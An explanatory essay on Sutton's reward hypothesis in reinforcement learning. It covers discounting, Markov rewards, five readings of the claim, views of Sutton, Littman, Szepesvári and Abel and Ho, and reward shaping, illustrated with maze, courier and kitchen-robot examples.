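# The reward hypothesis: what it claims and how it can be read

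## The claim and the terms it uses

The reward hypothesis is a claim about what it is to have a goal. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, put the claim in writing in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) quotes his statement that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can, in his words, be "well thought of" as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" (the reward).

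Sutton's claim is that, for anything a person, an animal or a machine might try to do, one could assign a number to each moment of the attempt so that trying to do it is equivalent to trying to get the largest total, on average. Lecture slides from McGill University list an animal that wants to minimize its hunger, a program that wants to win at the board game Go, and a kitchen robot that wants to maximize cleanliness. Those are easy cases, but the claim is bold because it covers "all" goals, and bolder because it uses a "scalar", which is a single number. If the kitchen robot should also be quick and break no plates, then speed, plates and cleanliness must all be combined into one number.

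Bowling and colleagues combine the reward hypothesis with a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy, who described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. They point out that anyone who accepts both must conclude that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

### The vocabulary

A bicycle courier can illustrate most of the terms. The courier is the agent, which makes the choices. The environment is everything the agent acts on and learns from, including the streets, traffic, weather and customers. A state is the situation at one moment, including the courier's position, the parcels in the bag and the colour of the next traffic light. An action is one of the choices open at that moment, such as turning left. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. Part of the courier's policy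 might be "take the canal path unless it is raining". The history is the full sequence of what the courier has seen and done since leaving the depot.

A reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step. For the courier, it might be four euros for delivering a parcel, minus twenty for a traffic fine, and zero at every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, which here is the courier's net earnings for the day.

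Researchers often give later rewards less weight in that sum. They do it with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that they write as γ (gamma). A courier who counts a fee that arrives next week at nine tenths of the same fee today has a weekly discount factor of 0.9. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \dots$$

With γ at 1 this is the plain sum, and with γ at 0 only the next reward counts. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using the discount factor. It keeps the total finite when the interaction might go on forever, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. He also interprets it as the probability that the interaction continues, so a factor of 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step. Sutton's sentence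 has no discount factor, but Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe an expected discounted sum as the typical way to specify his "cumulative sum", and most of the formal work allows for discounting.

The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. If one customer in five tips ten euros and the others tip nothing, the expected tip is two euros. An agent that maximizes expected return compares options only by their average return, regardless of how much the outcomes vary. It is therefore indifferent between a certain two euros and a one-in-five chance of ten.

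Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between Markov and history-based rewards. A Markov reward depends only on the current state (or observation) and the action taken. A flat fee for each parcel is Markov because the courier earns it for the current handover alone. A bonus for every tenth delivery in a row without a complaint is history-based because it also depends on the previous nine deliveries. This classification depends on what counts as the state, however. If the courier's phone displays the current run of deliveries without a complaint, that number is part of the state and the bonus becomes Markov. Murphy notes that most of the literature assumes a Markov reward, though he thinks that in general the reward will need to depend on history. His example is an agent in the video game Minecraft that is told to shear a sheep for its wool. A single frame may not show whether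 the agent has done it, so the reward model he describes uses the last several frames and the text of the goal.

A preference relation ranks outcomes by specifying which of any two is at least as good, with ties allowed. The courier may prefer eight deliveries on a dry day to ten in the rain. The ranking can also cover lotteries over outcomes, such as a guaranteed eight deliveries versus a coin toss between four and twelve. Bowling and colleagues formalize "goals and purposes" as a ranking of lotteries whose outcomes are whole histories. A reward then fits a goal, in an exact sense, if ranking the options by expected return gives the same order as the preference relation.

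Without such a ranking, the numbers mean very little. Abel and Ho say that a reward, whether a single 7 or a sequence such as 2, −1, 0, 4, has meaning only through the preferences it refers to.

### A maze with two routes

Often one person, the designer, has a goal and chooses the reward for a separate learning agent that pursues that goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) calls the designer Alice and the agent Bob. Suppose Alice wants Bob, a small robot, to get out of a maze with two ways out, one taking five steps and the other eight.

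She might begin with a reward of +1 for reaching the exit, zero everywhere else, and no discount. The short route, the long route, and a thousand steps of wandering that ends at the exit then all have a return of 1. This reward expresses a wish that Bob get out eventually, but not that he get out quickly, so a learning method that maximizes it won't necessarily settle on the short route.

If Alice wants Bob to be quick, she can keep the same reward and add a discount factor of 0.9. On the five-step route, the +1 arrives as the fifth reward, so the formula above multiplies it by 0.9 four times and the return is about 0.66. On the eight-step route, the formula multiplies it by 0.9 seven times and the return is about 0.48. Alice could instead drop both the +1 and the discount and give Bob a reward of −1 for every step, which makes the return −5 for the short route and −8 for the long one. Both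 methods give the short route the higher return.

The charge per step and the discounted prize rank any two routes of certain length the same way, but they can differ when the length is uncertain. Suppose Bob can choose between a passage of exactly six steps and a door that leads, with equal probability, to an exit one step away or a detour of eleven steps. Both options take six steps on average, so under the charge per step they have the same expected return, −6. Under the discounted prize, the passage is worth about 0.59 and the door about 0.67 (the average of 1 and 0.35), so Bob should choose the door. We can't tell from "Get out as fast as you can" which of the two Alice meant, and she may never have thought about it.

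Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward can change it. If Alice changes the reward for each step from −1 to −100, the returns become −500 and −800 and the short route still ranks first. If she instead adds 2 to the original reward, each step earns +1. The short route then returns 5 and the long route 8, and the best plan is never to leave the maze. This fits a result of Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward that represents a preference is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, with no added constant allowed.

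A goal stated in words does not determine a single reward. Several rewards may fit the words equally well but require different behavior from the agent, and a reward that looks suitable may turn out to express a different goal. This is not evidence against Sutton's claim, which is only that a good reward exists, but nobody can test that claim before deciding what makes a reward good.

### Five readings of the sentence

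Murphy writes that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". It also depends on what one means by "reward" and "well thought of", and people who argue over the hypothesis have often meant different things by these terms. Five readings cover most of what they have meant.

On the trivial reading, the hypothesis holds for every goal because its terms are loose enough to guarantee it. For example, a reward that may depend on the whole history can express almost anything. Bowling and colleagues use the word "trivially" for this case, given preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. An even looser standard requires only that the agent's behaviour maximize some reward. Every behaviour meets this standard because, as Abel and Herrmann (2025) point out in *Reward*, a lecture at Edinburgh, every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero.

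The strict reading defines the terms and keeps the word "all". It claims that every goal of a stated kind can be expressed by a reward of a stated, restricted kind, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* rejects the hypothesis under this reading. The paper offers proofs that no scalar Markov reward can express three classes of task: those with several objectives at once, those that call for caution about risk, and "modal" tasks.

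On the conditional reading, a suitable reward exists exactly for those goals that meet certain conditions. This reading is an alternative for someone who finds the first reading empty and the second too harsh. Bowling and colleagues take this approach, and say at the outset that they will neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. The remaining question is whether a sensible goal ought to meet those conditions.

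On the methodological reading, treating goals as reward maximization is a productive way to study and build agents, whether or not every goal fits. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three assumptions that shape much of the science of reinforcement learning, and one can judge such an assumption by what it has helped people do. Its convenience counts in its favor. As Abel and Ho observe, Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a technique that solves a long problem by combining the solutions of shorter ones, and so they fit many existing algorithms for planning and learning.

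The last reading is descriptive: people and animals in fact pursue their goals by maximizing something like a scalar reward. This is a claim about psychology and the brain. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a conference session where Sutton and the philosopher of mind Julia Haas discussed how the hypothesis relates to human decisions and moral thinking. The descriptive reading is the natural one in that context.

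Evidence that refutes one of the five may leave another unaffected. One of the goals in Abel and Herrmann's lecture can serve as a test. The goal is to reach the exit in five steps or, failing that, within ten, and otherwise not to bother. Suppose Bob takes a five-step route but can first step back and forth between two squares as often as he likes. Each such detour adds two steps, so his possible times are five, seven, nine, eleven and so on. Alice ranks five above seven, and seven equal to nine. If Bob's Markov reward depends only on his square and his move, with no discount, every detour adds the same amount to his return. That amount would have to be negative for five steps to beat seven, and zero for seven to equal nine, so no such reward can match Alice's ranking. Much the same argument applies with a discount factor.

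This example refutes the strict reading if the squares of the maze are the only states. It doesn't challenge the trivial reading, since a history-based reward can count the steps. Under the conditional reading, it is one more goal that fails the conditions for being expressed as a reward. An engineer who cares about the methodological reading would put a step counter where Bob can see it, which makes the count part of the state, and then give a reward of 2 for arrival by the fifth step, 1 for arrival by the tenth and nothing after that. The example doesn't affect the descriptive reading, because it involves no actual person or animal. Experiments showing that people choose in ways no single running total could explain would count against that reading, but they wouldn't invalidate any proof about Markov rewards.

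## What Sutton, Littman and others have said

The idea is older than the wording of the hypothesis. The first edition of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), the textbook Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto, has a section on goals and rewards. Sutton and Barto wrote there that the agent's goal is, roughly, to get as much total reward as it can over the long run. They conceded that stating goals this way "might at first appear limiting", but said it had proved flexible and widely applicable in practice. The first edition does not contain the hypothesis itself, though some papers cite it as the source.

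Sutton and Barto's evidence was a list of examples. A robot learning to walk gets reward in proportion to its forward motion. A robot that collects empty drink cans gets +1 for each can, and perhaps a negative reward when it bumps into something or somebody yells at it. A checkers program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. These examples come from engineering experience and don't amount to a claim about every goal. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto ask readers whether the framework can usefully represent all goal-directed learning tasks, and whether there are "any clear exceptions".

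In their course slides, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". They also say that a goal should specify what to achieve and not how, that it must lie outside the agent's direct control, and that the agent must be able to measure its success explicitly and often during its lifespan. If a woman's goal is for her grandchildren to remember her kindly after her death, it fails the last requirement, because she will never be able to check.

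Sutton's 2004 sentence has no such restrictions and covers "all" goals. The second edition of the textbook (2018) repeats it almost word for word, followed by the old examples and concession. In the notes at the end of the chapter, the authors credit Michael Littman, a computer scientist now at Brown University, with suggesting the hypothesis in a personal communication. They don't say whether he supplied the idea, the name or the wording.

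In the textbook, the sentence works partly as a definition. Sutton and Barto use reward to represent the agent's goal mathematically, and say that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward". But they also warn that a designer must choose rewards with care, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. This warning assumes that a reward can fail to match the designer's goal. The definition therefore applies only to the agent's goal, and whether a reward can capture what the designer wants remains an open question.

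### What the paraphrases leave out

Sutton's sentence is more cautious than the word "all" suggests. He writes about "what we mean by goals and purposes", which limits the hypothesis to our concepts, and he says only that these "can be well thought of" as maximizing reward. He does not claim that every agent with a goal has a reward signal inside it.

People who repeat the sentence often drop its caution. *Chapter 3*, a reader's online notes on the textbook, says that goals "can be thought of" as reward maximization, omitting "well". The omission matters because almost anything can be thought of as almost anything else, even when doing so isn't useful. "Well" sets a standard, though Sutton doesn't specify what it is.

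Some lecture slides have "can be described by" instead. That wording turns the claim into a question of expressive power, namely whether a suitable reward exists, and a mathematician can look for a proof or a counterexample. Taha explains the hypothesis as a claim about causes, that the aim of maximizing reward drives all of an artificial agent's actions. A person could accept that reward is a good way to think about goals and still deny that it drives anything, just as an ellipse can describe a planet's orbit without causing the planet to move.

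### Littman's own difficulties with it

Littman discussed the hypothesis in a guest lecture for an online course on reinforcement learning. Bochman (2022) summarizes the lecture in *Markov Decision Processes*, a student's notes on the course. Littman began with the saying about giving a man a fish. He compared giving the man a fish to traditional programming, and teaching him to fish to supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples of correct answers. He compared reinforcement learning to giving the man a need for fish and leaving him to work out the rest.

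According to Littman, anyone who accepts the hypothesis must then decide which rewards agents should maximize and design algorithms that maximize them. Choosing the rewards can be hard even for a modest task. His example was a car's air conditioning, which uses fuel to provide comfort. Fuel use is easy to measure but comfort is not, and the passengers may not even agree on the right temperature.

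He compared two ways of rewarding an agent for reaching a goal, both of which Alice tried in her maze. One gives a reward at the exit, and the other gives a penalty for every step. The exit reward alone gives the agent no reason to hurry, as Alice found, but the step penalty causes problems if the agent has a small chance of getting stuck forever. Suppose a passage out of the maze takes five steps but has one chance in a thousand of trapping Bob for good. Without a discount factor, a trapped Bob receives −1 at every step forever, so the expected return of the passage is minus infinity. This has two consequences that few people who want to get out quickly would intend. Bob should prefer any certain route, even one of a million steps, and the penalty doesn't distinguish this passage from one that traps him nine times in ten, because both have an expected return of minus infinity.

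Littman then raised objections to the hypothesis itself. One is that the target may be something other than cumulative reward, which cannot capture aversion to risk. For example, a courier may have good reasons to prefer a steady 100 euros a day to an even chance of nothing or 220, even though the gamble averages 110. One can reply that her reward is satisfaction, not euros, and that the second hundred euros adds less satisfaction than the first. This reply preserves the hypothesis in this case, but only if the reward can differ from anything shown on her payslip.

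His other example of what a cumulative reward fails to capture was diversity of behaviour. In the standard setting, with a Markov reward, at least one of the best policies always makes the same choice in the same state. If Alice wants Bob to vary his routes, she can make two routes equally rewarding, but Bob then does as well by always taking the same one as by alternating. To reward variety, she would have to include his past routes in the state.

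His remaining doubts about people were that good people do not usually pursue one goal single-mindedly, and that we may not know which goals we ought to pursue until we have had time to think. These doubts do not affect whether a reward exists for a given goal. Someone could accept that every goal has one and still think that reward maximization poorly describes a good life, or a person who is still finding out what to want.

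The lecturer, whom the textbook credits with the hypothesis, treats it as a conjecture to test. Bochman found this disappointing and complained that the lecture raised many questions without answering them. He suggested rejecting the hypothesis and building agents with several goals, though he noted that deciding what to do becomes harder when those goals conflict.

### Advice about what to work on

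Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning theorist, considers problems with several goals in his March 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. He gives two interpretations of Sutton's sentence. In the one he calls his own, the sentence is advice to concentrate on problems with a single objective, because researchers will make the fastest progress that way given the present state of the field. The narrower one is that a single reward function is enough for any problem we want our agents to solve.

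Szepesvári tests the narrower claim with constrained problems, in which the agent must maximize one reward while keeping its expected return on each of several others above a fixed minimum. His examples include a government that wants to slow the spread of a virus without losing too much economic output, and self-driving car software that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort. He thinks that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives, and calls this close to a tautology. He then asks whether somebody could translate those objectives into a single reward, and gives a small example in which the obvious translation, a weighted sum of the rewards, does not work even with the best weights.

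A problem that needs more than a single reward can refute the claim about every problem, but not the advice to study single rewards first. Researchers may do well to start with the simpler case, just as mechanics students start with frictionless surfaces. The advice can still be bad if researchers draw the wrong lessons from the simple case, or if they keep following it after it stops helping. Szepesvári ties the advice to the state of the field when he wrote, so his version could stop applying as the field changes.

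Abel and colleagues express a similar worry when they call the hypothesis a "dogma", meaning an implicit assumption. They still regard reinforcement learning as a good candidate for a complete paradigm for the science of intelligent agents, and they describe the changes they want as subtle shifts of emphasis. Bowling and colleagues, by contrast, treat the hypothesis as a thesis.

### McCarthy's definition

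Sutton's interest in goals comes from a larger interest in intelligence, which he defines, following McCarthy, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help achieve goals. If two couriers choose the same routes and one finishes earlier because she has a better bicycle, she is better able to achieve the goal but no more intelligent.

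The definition is only as clear as the word "goal", a problem Sutton discussed in a short 2016 essay. According to the online notes *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, he asked how anyone can tell whether a system, such as a thermostat, is trying to achieve something. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he answered that whether a system has a goal depends on its interaction with an observer, and that we should think of it as having one when that helps us understand its behaviour. Someone who feels cold can usefully think of a thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, but an electrician repairing it does better to think about the switch.

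The essay came twelve years after the hypothesis, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what Sutton meant in 2004. But it suggests that "well thought of" could mean "usefully thought of". On that reading, the hypothesis would be closer to Szepesvári's advice than to a theorem.

If achieving goals amounts to maximizing expected total reward, as the hypothesis claims, then by McCarthy's definition intelligence is the computational part of the ability to maximize that reward. Sutton drew this conclusion in a conversation with Stephen José Hanson, published in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). He called reward "a modern way to formulate the goal" and said that anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is therefore intelligent, "almost by definition".

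The "almost" is necessary because only McCarthy's half of the argument is a definition. If "goal" simply means a reward to maximize, the conclusion is true by definition. But if the hypothesis is a thesis that could be false, the conclusion could be false too. An agent might be good at achieving a goal that no reward can express, and it would then be intelligent by McCarthy's standard but not by Sutton's formula. Sutton's own phrase, "a modern way", is weaker than either version because it allows other ways.

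Hanson asked whether a furnace that keeps a room warm might count as a reward maximizer. Sutton replied that the two are similar, since both act on the world, but could also be called opposites, because someone tells the furnace what to do and it drives an error to zero, whereas a reward maximizer has to work out for itself what to do. One could still express the furnace's task as a reward of −1 for every degree of error, so the hypothesis can cover it. Sutton's distinction was that the furnace doesn't learn. He also said that intelligence comes in degrees and that cats have a good deal of it.

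### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, prompted that conversation, though its claim is different. They ask what could lead natural and artificial agents to behave intelligently in so many different ways. One possible answer is that each ability comes from pursuing a goal designed for it. Researchers have often framed social intelligence as a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own), language as a combination of tasks such as parsing and sentiment analysis, and perception as dividing an image into objects.

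The four authors propose that the single objective of maximizing reward is enough to drive behaviour that exhibits "most if not all" of the abilities associated with intelligence, among which they include knowledge, learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalization and imitation. They also write that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", a statement quoted at the start of *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning* in an online textbook.

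The board game Go illustrates the idea. Earlier work on the game treated shape recognition, local tactics and the endgame as separate problems. The program AlphaGo had one objective, to win as often as possible, and its abilities in all three areas served that objective.

The reward hypothesis claims that every goal has a matching reward, while *Reward is enough* claims that abilities follow from maximizing a reward. Either could be true without the other. Even if no Markov reward can express Alice's wish for Bob to get out within five steps or, failing that, ten, an animal whose only reward is food might still develop a good memory and keen eyesight in a place where food is hard to find. And even if every goal does have a perfect reward, an agent that maximizes reward in an empty maze would have no use for language. The surroundings have to make an ability worth having, and the reward hypothesis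 makes no claim about them.

*Reward is enough* therefore makes a factual claim, and experiments with agents in rich environments could count for or against it. Peter Vamplew and others have argued in reply that a scalar reward is not enough. Hanson complained that the paper says too little about how an agent forms internal models of its world. Sutton answered that the paper is about the problem and leaves out the methods for solving it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He said that an agent needs a model to get reward, so the reward gives it a reason to build one. His answer narrows the thesis considerably. If a particular learning method failed to produce language, for example, that would not refute the thesis, because Sutton never claimed that any particular method would succeed.

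Hanson also raised a problem about how children learn language. A mother corrects her child's "we go to the store" to "we went", and the child carries on saying "we go". Children learn the past tense eventually, but it is hard to identify the reward they learn from. Sutton responded to the wider charge of behaviourism, the school of psychology that avoided talk of inner states. He pointed out that reinforcement learning researchers study what goes on inside the mind, but he did not say what the child's reward is.

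### Sutton on people

Sutton told Hanson that "maybe we are just reward maximisers", and very complicated ones in a very complicated world. He admitted that the idea can seem "almost demeaning", as if our lives were only about pleasure and pain. He compared it with the discovery that a person is an arrangement of atoms, which we have learned to live with. Here Sutton treats the hypothesis as a factual claim about people, although his "maybe" makes the claim tentative.

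Sutton said in the same conversation that the explanations people give for their behaviour are "generally not the truth". If he is right, asking people why they do things, or whether they feel like reward maximizers, can neither support nor refute the thesis.

Sutton has since explained his own behaviour in this way. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he recalled a serious illness and wondered why he had kept doing research when he might have had only a few months to live. He cited a saying, which he thought was Benjamin Franklin's, that people nearly always act from habit or vanity, and decided that his own reason was probably habit. Vanity is easy to describe as seeking a reward, namely admiration, but habit is harder to fit because it can continue after the reward has stopped. Sutton told the story half as a joke, and by his own standard we shouldn't rely on it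 much.

His 2023 session with Julia Haas dealt with people at more length. According to Taha, who mostly reports what the two said jointly, they separated reward from pleasure and pain, which are biological signals of reward and do not always match it. An athlete, for example, may endure pain in training for a later achievement, which is the reward. The example is little help if "reward" means whatever a person achieves by reaching her goals, because then she pursues reward by definition and no observation of athletes could show otherwise.

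Taha's example from morality is easier to test. People may pick up their litter partly because others approve of it. Here the reward is social approval, which an observer can measure separately from the behaviour. If people picked up just as much litter when they were certain nobody would know, approval would be a poor explanation. Sutton and Haas applied the same idea to whole societies. On this account, a society's norms change as the rewards for following them change.

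They also discussed a "rational intelligence" that might set goals which serve a longer purpose but don't maximize immediate reward. The sum in Sutton's sentence already includes later rewards, so this would be an exception to the hypothesis only if the longer purpose didn't bring a greater total.

Sutton and Haas said in the session that we cannot choose what motivates us, so a person who enjoys pizza can't simply decide to dislike it. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto likewise place the source of reward outside the agent, even when it is physically inside the body, because an agent that could declare itself rewarded would have no reason to do anything else. The session ended with Sutton and Haas disagreeing over exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain, and over whether to recognize artificial agents as individuals.

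### What Sutton does not count as a goal

In a 2025 interview titled *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, don't have goals. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that this is not a goal, because a model that predicts tokens has no effect on which tokens arrive. He considers having a goal the essence of intelligence, and thinks a system without one merely behaves.

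Sutton also told Patel that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". Without a goal, he argued, nothing is better than anything else, so an agent has nothing to know about what it should do. He is again using the hypothesis as a definition, this time of acting well.

Patel pointed out that language models trained further by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but objected that mathematics is closer to computation and planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from experience.

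Sutton's remark about tokens limits the hypothesis in a way that its wording does not. Prediction can easily be written as a reward, with +1 for every correct guess, and a program that guesses well would then be maximizing a cumulative scalar signal. Sutton still denies that it has a goal. One can question where he draws the line, since a weather forecaster has no influence on the weather, yet most of us would say that she aims to forecast it correctly. But his position is consistent with the 2004 sentence, under which every goal amounts to maximizing some reward. It does not follow that every system that maximizes a score has a goal.

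## What "goal", "reward" and "well thought of" can mean

A couple buy a robot and tell it to keep the kitchen clean at night without waking anyone. On Monday the robot cleans everything silently. On Tuesday it also cleans everything, but at two o'clock it drops a pan lid and wakes the baby, who is asleep again by three. On Wednesday it leaves a greasy pan in the sink because scrubbing would make too much noise. Whether the robot achieved its goal each night depends on what a goal is.

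### Four things a goal could be

A goal could be a state to reach, such as a clean kitchen and a sleeping family at seven in the morning. By that standard Tuesday was as good as Monday, because the two mornings look the same. But the couple also care about what happens during the night, which a description of the morning leaves out.

The goal could instead be an intention that a person can state, in this case the couple's sentence. Monday fulfils it. Tuesday and Wednesday both fall short, and the sentence gives no way to tell which is worse. It also omits many things the couple would insist on if asked, such as leaving enough hot water for the morning.

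Some of the formal work treats a goal as a set of acceptable policies. The couple then judge the robot's policy, its rule for acting, rather than any single night. If they accept a careful routine that drops something about once a year, they can't complain about Tuesday's accident, and a reckless routine is still unacceptable when Monday happens to be quiet. The set separates good policies from bad ones, but it doesn't distinguish a slightly bad policy from a terrible one.

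The remaining option is a ranking of outcomes, and Bowling and colleagues extend this ranking to lotteries over whole histories. Parents of a baby who sleeps badly might rank Monday first, Wednesday second and Tuesday last. A couple who bake for a living and expect a hygiene inspector might rank Tuesday above Wednesday, even though they gave the robot the same instruction.

To have a ranking, the couple need an answer for every pair of outcomes. Abel and colleagues doubt that people always have one. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. A small improvement to one outcome can distinguish a missing answer from a tie. Suppose the couple can't say whether Tuesday or Wednesday was worse. If the two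 nights were exactly equal, a slightly less greasy pan would make Wednesday better. If the couple still can't decide, they have no ranking of the two nights, and a designer who gives each night a number is inventing a ranking for them.

### Goals, habits and knowledge

These definitions leave open how a goal guides an agent. Abel and Ho pick out two features of goals, without offering them as a strict definition. A goal directs behaviour toward whatever would achieve it, and it combines with other goals and with new knowledge. These features distinguish goals from desires, which may never affect what anyone does, and from habits, which may persist when they no longer make sense.

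Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by changing the circumstances in which a behavior was learned. For example, they let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, then move the water and watch whether the rat keeps going to the old place. The couple could run a similar test by going away for the weekend and telling the robot that the house is empty. If the robot's goal is to wake nobody, it can run the noisy dishwasher at midnight, but if it only has a habit of being quiet, it won't.

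Combining goals differs from combining behaviours. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. To get all three, it must combine the goals first and then plan. Similarly, averaging scrubbing a pan and standing still gives half-hearted scrubbing, which leaves grease and may still wake the baby. A plan that combines the goals of a clean pan and a sleeping baby might be to let the pan soak until six.

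Rewards make it easy to combine goals because a designer can add them. She gives the robot positive reward for cleanliness and negative reward for noise, and it plans to maximize the total. But she has to choose how much noise a clean pan is worth, and that choice determines whether Tuesday or Wednesday was the worse night.

### What a reward of 7 stands for

Abel and Ho's main proposal is to borrow the distinction in linguistics between syntax, which is the form of an expression and the rules for building it, and semantics, which is its meaning. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" differ in syntax but describe the same event. Abel and Ho treat rewards as the words of a language for goals, the rule for adding rewards over time and averaging them over chance as its grammar, and a preference relation over policies as its meaning.

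A list of rewards doesn't express a goal until somebody chooses how to add them. Without a discount, the rewards 2, −1, 0, 4 total 5 and the rewards 3, 0, 0, 0 total 3, so the first sequence is better. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first total falls to 2 while the second stays at 3, so the second sequence is better. A total is also only useful for comparison. If a policy's expected return is 4.3, we can't judge how good the policy is until we know the expected return of another policy.

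On this view, a designer can rewrite a reward without changing what it means. Designers often add bonuses on the way to a distant goal, which is known as reward shaping. A runner training for a marathon might reward herself for every day on which she beats the previous day's time. Abel and Ho point out that she must also dislike getting slower, or her best plan is to slow down and speed up again forever. They cite the condition that Andrew Ng and colleagues found in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

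$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over $T$ moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All plans start from the same state $s_0$. If the designer also sets the potential to zero at the end, every plan collects the same total bonus and the ranking of plans doesn't change.

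Suppose the potential in the kitchen is minus the number of dirty plates, with no discount. The robot then gains 1 point for washing a plate and loses 1 point for dirtying it. Without the loss, it could earn fifty points a night by dirtying and rewashing the same plate fifty times.

Abel and Ho use two standards for when rewards have the same meaning. They define meaning as a ranking of policies, but they describe shaping as preserving the best behaviour, which is a weaker requirement. For example, the worried parents and the bakers agree that Monday's performance was best but disagree about how to rank the rest. If a robot is too clumsy to match that performance often, the lower part of the ranking is what matters.

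A deeper problem is that preferences may not be the meaning of a goal at all. *Three Dogmas*, which Abel and Ho wrote with Anna Harutyunyan two years earlier, calls preferences "just another language for characterizing goals". If so, a ranking is also a notation, and something else has to give it meaning, perhaps what the couple would choose on reflection or what would be good for them. The newer paper only speculates that any account of goals tied to experience can ultimately be expressed as a preference relation. The mathematical results about the reward hypothesis start from preferences or something similar, so they show how well one notation translates into another. They apply to "all of what we mean by goals" only to the extent that preferences capture what we mean.

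### Goals that shape the state, and goals that end

In the usual setup, a designer first defines the states and then attaches rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, reverse this order. They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. A hungry rat prefers ways of moving through a maze that are likely to end at food. When the same rat is thirsty, it has a different ranking and so a different goal.

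The goal then determines what the agent needs to tell apart. If you only want to reach the park, all the routes there count as one. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass your favourite café and those that don't. Amir and colleagues call each class of equally good distributions a telic state, from the Greek for "end". They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different objects as cups because we use them all for drinking. They apply it to psychology because an animal, unlike a chess program, has no designer to provide a correct list of states.

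If the goal determines what the states are, they can include whatever a Markov reward needs, such as a record of whether the baby has woken tonight. For the reward hypothesis, this makes the claim that a Markov reward exists easier to defend but less informative.

A ranking of distributions can also express preferences that an expected sum has trouble expressing. Suppose the couple will keep a robot that wakes the baby on at most one night in a hundred, and will return it if it exceeds that rate. They don't care how far below the limit it stays. The rule is about the rate, so no single night breaks it. If the reward is a fixed penalty for each waking, the expected penalty rises steadily with the rate, with no jump at one in a hundred.

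Curiosity is a different kind of goal. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, study the desire for one particular piece of information. In their example, the reader of a detective story learns of a dark splash on a white-papered wall and wants to know how it got there. She can't describe the state she is trying to reach, because that would require knowing the answer. She has only what they call an inostensible concept, a "known unknown" that she builds from ideas she already has, such as fluids and walls.

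The reader's goal also ends when she achieves it. A rat will press a lever again and again for food, but once the reader learns that two clergymen threw soup at the wall, she has no reason to reread the page. Ady and colleagues concede that few experiments have directly confirmed that curiosity stops when satisfied. If she were rewarded each time she read the page, she would maximize her reward by rereading it forever. The reward hypothesis can still hold if the state includes what she knows as well as her surroundings, and she is rewarded only for going from not knowing to knowing, which can happen only once.

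Two other properties on their list are harder to handle. Curiosity can vanish when something distracts the reader before she gets her answer. If the answer carried a fixed reward, finding it would be worth as much after the distraction as before. People also seek out curiosity, for instance by buying mystery novels, so they want to acquire a goal that they don't yet have. The pleasure of the solution may plausibly outweigh the frustration of waiting for it, but this explanation puts the reward in the whole experience of reading and not in the answer. Ady and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation of reinforcement learning, and they built a simple reinforcement learning agent that heads for the target of its curiosity and learns over time to prefer places that make it curious.

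### Where the number comes from

Sutton calls reward a "received" signal, which can mean several things. The environment may send the number, as a video game sends a score. The agent may compute it from what it observes, as the robot could by counting crumbs in a camera image. Or the designer may supply it, perhaps by pressing a button each morning.

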